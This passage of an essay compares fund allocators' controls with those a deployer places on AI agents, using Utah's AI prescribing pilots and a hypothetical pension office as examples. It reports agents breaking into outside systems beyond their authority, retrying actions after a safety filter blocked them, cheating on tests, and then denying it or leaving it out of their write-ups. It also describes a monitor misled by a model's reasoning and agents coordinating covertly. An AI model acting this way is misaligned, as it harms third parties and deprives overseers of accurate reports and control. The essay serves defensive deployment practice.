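The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

| Patients reviewed without an error | The error rate could still be as high as |
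|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla's first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic's first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla's first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic's first two phases) | 0.24% |

Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. With 20,000 patients, even an error rate of 0.24% would mean 48 errors.

Nolla can also move to the next stage if physicians disagree with five of the first 100 prescriptions, because that meets the 95% target, but the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. A system that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time has an 18% chance of passing, while one with a true rate of 4%, close to what Nolla reports from earlier cases, has a 21% chance of failing.

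Two good doctors may choose different creams, so a disagreement is not always an error. Nolla uses two independent physicians, which can show how often doctors disagree with each other. But a high agreement rate can also hide a serious fault. If one treatment suits 95 patients in 100, a program that prescribes it to everybody will reach the target and be wrong about the other five. Doctronic has to report agreement on approvals and refusals separately, which makes this kind of fault easier to see.

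The requirement of no serious adverse events is weaker than it sounds. A system that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would get through 500 patients without such an event about 61% of the time.

#### Three assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that later cases resemble the reviewed ones. This is more plausible for acne than for Doctronic's 192 medicines, five of which the agreement classes as anti-clotting drugs. If requests were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven of the first 250 patients would be renewing one of them. Seven cases without an error are still consistent with an error rate as high as 35%. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. That would be a much better test, but the signed agreement counts the first 250 patients across all classes.

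A clean record with ordinary patients is also weak evidence of how the system will handle people who try to trick it, or how it will perform in new uses. Fadul hopes to extend Nolla's service to teenagers aged 13 and over, and Doctronic's founders hope to add new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Each extension would need a separate count starting from zero.

For the early results to remain valid, the model must also stay the same. Doctronic says in its proposal that it will use clinical outcomes to retrain the AI, but the agreement doesn't require a retrained version to repeat the early phases. A version released after the 1,250th patient could start work based on an older version's record. The state could ask Doctronic to run each new version on the stored cases and send every changed decision to a physician.

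Finally, reviewers have to notice the errors. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*, or 1.2% after 500 patients. Reviewers may also be more likely to miss an error when they see the AI's answer before forming their own. Nolla could have them write down a treatment first, or add some deliberately wrong prescriptions to the ones they review and count how many they catch.

It also matters whether the people checking an AI prescriber are independent of the company that runs it. Fadul advises Nolla and is also on the team of physicians overseeing the pilot. The companies write the monthly reports that the state relies on, much as fund managers often write their own risk reports. Nolla's agreement allows auditors vetted by the state to receive anonymised patient data, so an outsider could recheck some of the decisions.

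### Sampling after approval ends

Once physicians stop reviewing every case, the company has to detect any decline in the AI's accuracy from a sample. Suppose the AI issues 500 prescriptions a week, its usual error rate is 0.5%, and a physician checks 50 prescriptions at random. The physician will find at least one error in about one week in five, even if the AI's accuracy hasn't changed. To avoid frequent false alarms, the company might investigate only when the physician finds at least two errors in a week.

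| True error rate | Chance of an alarm each week | Average wait for an alarm | Errors issued during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (no decline) | 2.6% | 38 weeks | A false alarm |
| 1% | 9% | 11 weeks | 56 |
| 3% | 44% | 2.2 weeks | 34 |

The smaller decline lets more errors through because the sample takes much longer to reveal it. Adding up the errors over several weeks would help detect a slow decline. Checking once a month could delay the first warning of a sudden decline by several weeks, so it matters whether Nolla's sample is weekly or monthly.

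Checking a percentage of prescriptions also works badly in a small programme. If the AI issued only 50 prescriptions a week, a 10% sample would contain five. With an error rate of 3%, the sample would contain two errors only about once in 118 weeks, more than twice the length of the pilot. The company would do better to check a fixed number each week until the programme grows.

Nolla's patients also check in every week, and those who do not improve go to a clinician. These check-ins should reveal many treatments that irritate the skin or fail to work. The random sample is still needed to catch errors that patients cannot notice.

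### Starting small, as an allocator would

An allocator can also grant authority in stages, by giving a new manager $10 million, restricting what the manager may trade, and adding money as results accumulate. Utah's list of approved medicines is like the trading restrictions, and the first 100 patients are like the first $10 million. But an allocator risks its own money, while any harm in Utah falls on patients.

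The 3/*n* bound gives a rough guide to how quickly authority can grow. Suppose whoever grants the authority will accept at most 12 errors in the next stage. After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, so the next stage can cover 400 cases. That happens to be the size of Nolla's second stage if the 500 patients include the first 100. After 500 clean cases, the next stage can cover 2,000.

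Prescriptions provide evidence of skill faster than investments do. A doctor can judge each prescription separately within days, whereas a fund's returns reflect both skill and luck, and it may take decades to tell them apart. Acne treatment also gives quick feedback, and a patient can stop using a cream that does not suit them.

Many important decisions lack these advantages. A bank's AI could approve 500 five-year loans in a week, but the bank would not know for years how many borrowers default. Until then, a reviewer could judge only whether each approval looked sensible.

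The bound also covers only how often errors happen, not how much they cost. At an error rate of 0.6%, mistakes that cost $100 each work out to an average of 60 cents per decision, while mistakes that cost $10 million each work out to $60,000.

Granting authority in stages can even make a rare disaster worse. Suppose an allocator puts $10 million into a fund that, like Capital Decimation Partners, secretly sells disaster insurance, and doubles the stake after every good year. If the disaster comes in the fifth year, the allocator will have $160 million in the fund. An AI agent that fails rarely but catastrophically would have the most authority after its longest run of successes. A fixed limit on what it can do, however good its record, would contain the damage.

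## Which investor practices carry over to AI agents and which do not

A deployer can copy some of allocators' practices almost unchanged. Others depend on features of investing that don't carry over to AI agents, such as losses being limited to the money invested.

| Practice | Does it carry over? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent custody | Yes | The deployer can keep logs, passwords and payment rights outside the agent's control |
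| Change control | Mostly | The deployer controls its own instructions and tools, but the developer controls the model |
| Risk reports | Partly | They cover known faults, and agents describe their own work unreliably |
| Track record | Partly | It grows quickly but may not apply to a new version or new conditions |
| Staged authority | Partly | It suits frequent decisions whose errors are small and soon visible |
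| Withdrawal | Partly | Switching an agent off is quick but does not undo its actions |
| Diversification | Mostly not | Many agents run on the same few models |
| Personal stakes and penalties | Not for the agent | Only the developer and deployer can lose money or face prosecution |

### Independent custody

A custodian holds a fund's assets so the manager can trade them but not take them. A deployer can build the same separation into its own systems. For example, an agent that handles invoices can send each payment request to a separate program that holds the bank password. That program checks the amount and the supplier's account against the deployer's records, then pays. Each system the agent uses also writes its own log to storage the agent cannot edit.

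The four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026 show what can happen when an agent is given access by mistake. Claude models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find information hidden on a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers get most of their add-on software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 found a password in a file on an outsider's machine and used it to take full control of that machine.

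A deployer therefore has to withhold its own passwords and also look for others that an agent might come across. The deployer should also test any block on internet access by trying to get past it.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives some reassurance about logs. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But an agent that erased its traces would be less likely to appear on such a list. Like a custodian's records, logs can also show that an agent paid a supplier, but not that the deployer owed the money.

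### Change control

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. A system prompt contains the instructions a model receives before each conversation. Grok began posting replies about "white genocide", according to The Decoder. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke the company's policies.

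xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt, but whoever made this one got around it, IT-Online reports. The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts. It had given a similar explanation for an incident in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee, so its controls had apparently failed twice in about three months.

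Changing Grok's prompt, like changing Two Sigma's parameters, could alter the system's behaviour without changing the underlying model. Publishing the prompt lets outsiders spot a change, but does not prove that the published text is the one in use. A deployer can check this for its own agent by storing a short code calculated from the approved instructions and recalculating it before each session. If one character has changed, the codes will differ and the system can block the session. The people who write the instructions should not be able to switch off this check.

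The deployer has much less control over the model itself. It can ask for a fixed version and for notice before the developer withdraws it, but it has to rely on the developer's judgement about what goes into each version.

Anthropic made one such judgement that it now regards as a mistake. It trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately, on which it earned a reward only for accepting failure. Staff found the version trained without these tasks more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, within the usual variation between training runs, so Anthropic released that version. Anthropic later concluded that leaving out the tasks had probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. A record of changes would have helped investigators afterwards but could not have prevented the error, because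 Anthropic had tested and approved the change.

### Risk reports

A developer can report only the faults that its tests have found. Anthropic found no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents. In July, it described three cases, which it considered closer to operational failures than to misalignment because the models kept writing that their targets were part of a simulation. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. A deployer should treat a developer's first report of an incident as provisional.

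Even an outside evaluator may need the developer's consent to publish its report. METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff before it could publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

#### What agents report about their own work

Deployers may also rely on an agent's own summary of what it did. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested how accurate such summaries are. They asked two models to invent a way of training language models that would match a recent human method neither had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours on specialised chips. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5's produced no improvement.

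Both models reran nearly identical experiments, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its own reruns at all. The write-ups described at length mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms came from, though they said nothing directly untrue.

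A backtest may look good only because the manager tried many strategies and reported the best one, and an investor usually cannot find out how many were tried. A deployer that holds the logs can count an agent's attempts. If the log shows 40 identical runs and the write-up reports one, the deployer can adjust for luck, since the best of 40 will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean by chance alone.

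Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A more specific question may get a more accurate answer. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to do this, it answered yes 75% of the time. When asked who had given the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, it always conceded that it had no permission. But a model may also concede because the question implies it did something wrong.

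Many deployers use a second model to monitor the first, but the monitor can also be misled. When one of Anthropic's monitors read the record of the Mythos 5 incident, including the model's written reasoning, it flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed, because the reasoning had repeatedly claimed that everything was simulated. In another incident, however, the monitor caught an internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm it was causing and described it in its reasoning. A deployer should therefore run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

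### Track record

An agent can handle more cases in a month than a fund manager has monthly returns in a career. If reviewers found no errors in 3,000 decisions, the 3/*n* bound applied to Utah's pilots would put the error rate at no more than 0.1%. But it is hard to know which future decisions that figure applies to.

#### When the model changes

Suppose a deployer needs to review 3,000 decisions to have an adequate record of a model, and its staff can review 200 a week. The record will take 15 weeks to build. If the developer replaces the model every 26 weeks and each version needs a new record, the deployer will lack an adequate one for more than half the time.

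Assuming that each version is at least as safe as the last would be risky. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 exercise and measured how often each model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
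| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |

Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because the testing was meant to provoke bad behaviour. Still, the rate for Mythos 5 is so much higher than the others that a clean record from Opus 4.7 would have been of little use in predicting it.

Rerunning stored cases on each new version, as suggested for Doctronic, preserves some of the old record's value. This works well for separate decisions, such as whether to approve an invoice, but less well for an agent that takes hundreds of steps, because a different choice at step 10 creates a situation the stored record does not contain.

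#### When tests differ from use

Public test results can help people choose a model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also differed between versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus, at 14.1% for Opus 5 and 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

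Small differences mean little because the 95% range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so developers cannot train on them. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to some of the same developers.

A deployer cannot multiply such a rate by its own number of cases, because Gray Swan chose scenarios that give an agent an opportunity to cheat. Results can also be too flattering if a model recognises a test and behaves better. NIST, the American standards agency, also found that some agents passed tests by looking up information they would not have had in real use.

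Anthropic's results suggest that a model may behave worse when it thinks it is in a test, which is a less familiar problem. Its newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But in the original incident, Mythos 5 said the same thing while attacking real systems. Anthropic thinks the models may be too ready to assume they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. Testers might therefore overestimate the danger if their test looks artificial, but a model might also behave worse in a real workplace that looks artificial.

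General tests also give little information about how well an agent will do a particular job. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested several models on its own routine work, and that the best scored 65% against the standards Epoch applies to its staff. A deployer will learn more by running an agent on the deployer's own real cases for a few weeks while staff still make the decisions.

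### Staged authority

Giving an agent authority in stages suits decisions that are frequent and can be judged quickly, like Utah's, but it protects much less against a rare disaster. An agent with general tools may also do things its current stage does not allow.

Clear instructions can reduce this risk considerably. Anthropic reran Opus 4.7's attack on the real company from points within it and changed what the model could see.

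| What Anthropic added | Reruns in which the model still used the company's systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 69% |
| A record showing that the company was real and years old | About 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | About 23%, nearly all only reading |
| A firm instruction that access was prohibited | 0% |

Telling Opus 4.7 exactly what was off limits worked much better than showing it that the company was real. Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and when a safety filter blocked its actions, it often tried similar ones. A deployer should write the limits into the agent's instructions and enforce them with software, such as a payment program that rejects payments above a set amount.

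Every stage also needs a way for the agent to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the testing software made the command fail. It tried to give up seven more times, and in the meantime broke into an outsider's machine. An agent that can always pass a case to a person has less reason to look for a forbidden way of finishing it.

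### Withdrawal

A hedge fund investor may wait months to withdraw money, whereas a deployer can revoke an agent's access in seconds. But revoking access does not undo what the agent has already done. PyPI removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. Opus 4.7 attacked a company and deleted a user's account there. Deployers can make revoking access more useful by delaying an agent's payments, deletions and messages, so that a person has time to cancel them.

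A deployer also needs people who can do the agent's work when it is switched off. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a week with an agent, and its remaining staff can handle 300 without it. A four-week shutdown would leave a backlog of 2,800 cases. Managers who expect that backlog may hesitate to switch the agent off, so whether a deployer can use its right to withdraw depends partly on how many trained staff it has.

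### Where the comparison breaks down

**Harm to others.** An investor can normally lose only the stake they chose to risk, but an agent can harm people who never agreed to take part. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed the site for weaknesses and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* describes an earlier test by the UK institute in which agents took unauthorised actions online. A deployer that considers only its own possible losses will tend to give an agent too much authority.

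Funds can calculate their returns daily, but feedback on many other decisions is slow or never comes. If an agent wrongly refuses a benefit and the claimant does not appeal, the benefits office may never find out. To get this feedback, the deployer has to have people decide a random sample of cases again.

**Shared models.** An allocator can divide money among managers who use different methods, but a deployer that divides work among ten agents may be using ten copies of one model. In Opus 4.7's incident, all four separate runs mistook the same real company for the fictional target. Using another copy as a reviewer adds less protection than it seems to. If two independent reviewers each miss 5% of errors, only 0.25% of errors will get past both, but if the reviewers have identical blind spots, the full 5% will.

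Agents can also influence each other. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents communicated and collaborated before attacking Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. Using models from different developers and blocking contact between them should help, but the choice of developers is limited, since the seven models that cheated least in Gray Swan's tests all came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

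**Punishment.** A dishonest fund manager risks prison, a ban from the industry and the loss of future fees. Investors can reasonably expect these threats to deter some fraud, though they do not always work, as Allianz showed. An agent has no savings or career to lose, so a contract or law has to penalize its developer and deployer instead. The developer might then change how it trains the model, and the deployer might tighten the limits on what the agent can do. Vetting people's motives also has no close equivalent for agents. The models in Anthropic's incidents did serious harm even though Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task.

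### Can reliability justify trust without an explanation?

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when people understand a field poorly, verifying that a method gives accurate results matters more than explaining how it does so. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. Doctors have also had convincing explanations for treatments that did not work. London still thought regulators should require evidence for each specific use of an opaque system and discourage uses without it.

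Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, took the opposite view for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she criticised the common practice of building a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one. The explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the original, nobody would need the original. She also denied that making a model understandable usually means giving up accuracy. One of her examples uses three short rules to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on age, sex and number of past offences. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial system that some American courts used. A defendant who can read the rules can notice if someone has entered the wrong number of offences.

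London and Rudin disagree partly about facts. If a simple model is equally accurate, London's argument gives no reason to prefer the opaque one. Rudin's strongest evidence comes from data that fits in a table, such as ages and past offences. Simple rules for reading a handwritten letter or a scanned certificate are much harder to write.

Later work has strengthened both positions. *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) sets out what could justify relying on an opaque medical system, including formal testing and a history of successful use, but adds that a reliable result does not by itself tell a doctor what to do for a patient. *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) supports Rudin's criticism by arguing that explanations of individual decisions are often misleading,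 but its remedy, thorough validation, is closer to London's. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) supports Rudin's side by arguing that when many different models fit a set of data about equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them.

A system can be reliable enough to justify using it and still not give the people it affects everything they are owed. If an office refuses 1,000 claims and 990 of the refusals are correct, the ten people wrongly refused still need to know the reasons so they can challenge the decision. An investor has less need for reasons, because a fund that picks the wrong share has not wronged its client. For decisions about people's rights, London's standard seems adequate for approving a claim but too weak for refusing one.

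#### What interpretability can verify in 2026

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. If they could do this dependably, deployers might not have to choose between a reliable model and one they can explain.

Anthropic used such methods, including one that describes a model's internal activity in words, to study its incidents. The results suggested that the internal research model was building a justification for continuing its attack even as it said it would stop if the target were real. Anthropic called this evidence weak, and said the same of signs that Mythos 5 was less sure of its surroundings than it claimed. These methods can give investigators a reason to doubt a model's explanation, but in this case they could not establish what the model believed, and Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the model's biased reasoning.

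Anthropic learned more by changing the evidence and rerunning the models. When Mythos 5 got clearer evidence that it was not in a simulation, it mentioned possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before. It stopped the behavior only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated belief in a simulation did not fully explain its actions. Deployers can run similar experiments without access to a model's internals, much as a fund can test its system's stated reason for buying yen.

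OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) also relies on a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who try to provoke bad behaviour. It describes where each method falls short.

### A pension office decides whether to use an agent

Suppose a public pension office receives 1,000 claims a week from the widows and widowers of its members. About 600 are simple, with complete documents and no dispute. The average pension is $800 a month, and a wrong approval typically goes unnoticed for six months, so it costs $4,800. The claimant may also suffer if the office demands the money back. The office's staff wrongly approve about 1% of simple claims.

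The office decides that the agent may approve simple claims for up to $1,500 a month or refer them to staff, but may never refuse one. The agent will read the certificates and match them to the member's record. Ordinary software will then calculate the pension from the published rules, because those rules are simple enough to check.

**Custody.** The agent can read claims but cannot edit them, change bank details, send messages or use the internet. The office's technical staff try to get past each restriction before the trial. A separate program holds the payment password and makes payments once a week, so staff can cancel an approval before any money moves. The program will not start more than 600 new pensions a week or pay more than $550,000 in first instalments, whatever the agent requests.

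The agent starts with a trial, working without any authority until it has recommended 1,000 approvals. Two employees decide each of those claims without seeing the agent's answer, and a senior colleague settles any disagreement. The agent passes if at most one recommendation was wrong. The office could then be 95% confident that the agent's true error rate is below about 0.5%, which is half the staff's rate. The office wants a lower rate than the staff's because a fault in the agent could affect every similar claim. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% would have about a 4% chance of passing, while one with a rate of 0.05% would have a 91% chance.

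The office also adds 50 faulty claims to the trial. Some include a forged death certificate or rely on a marriage that ended in divorce. Others contain hidden instructions to approve the claim. The agent must refer all 50. Even if it does, it might still approve up to 6% of similar faulty claims, so the office repeats the test every month with new examples. Staff change the names and birthplaces in copies of 200 genuine claims to check that irrelevant details do not affect the result.

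**Limits after the trial.**

| Stage | Approvals allowed | Checked by staff before payment | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 a week | 60 chosen at random | Eight weeks without a shutdown |
| Second | 600 a week | 60 chosen at random | None, because this is the permanent limit |

**Stopping rules.** The office suspends the agent if staff find two wrong approvals among the 240 they check in any four weeks. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of a false alarm in a given four-week period is about 2.5%. If the rate has risen to 1%, the chance of a suspension is 69%, and at 3% it is 99%. At the higher limit, an agent with a 1% error rate would make about 24 wrong approvals in four weeks. The ones staff missed would cost about $100,000 if they all ran for six months, but staff would recheck recent approvals after a suspension and could end many of the wrong ones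 sooner.

Some actions lead to immediate suspension, even if every decision the agent has made so far was correct. These include any attempt to use a password the office did not provide, access a system that is not on the approved list or alter a log. The official who can suspend the agent does not work for the department whose budget benefits from the agent.

The developer must keep the approved version available for a year and give 90 days' notice before withdrawing it. A new version, or any change to the instructions, has to go through the trial again. With about 600 simple claims arriving each week, the trial takes roughly two weeks if the agent recommends approving most of them. If the old version becomes unavailable before the new one has passed, staff take over.

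**Withdrawal.** The office keeps enough trained staff to decide 700 claims a week. Without the agent, the backlog would grow by 300 a week, reaching 1,200 after four weeks. The office thinks it could clear that many with overtime, so it reviews its staffing whenever it expects a suspension to last more than a month.

An agent that can only approve claims can still harm people whose claims it does not approve. Suppose it refers 20% of simple claims with domestic certificates and 60% of those with foreign ones. Claimants who married abroad would then wait longer. The office therefore compares the two groups' waiting times each month and moves staff to the slower group. If that group still waits longer than it did before the office began using the agent, the office cuts the number of claims the agent may approve until the delay is gone.
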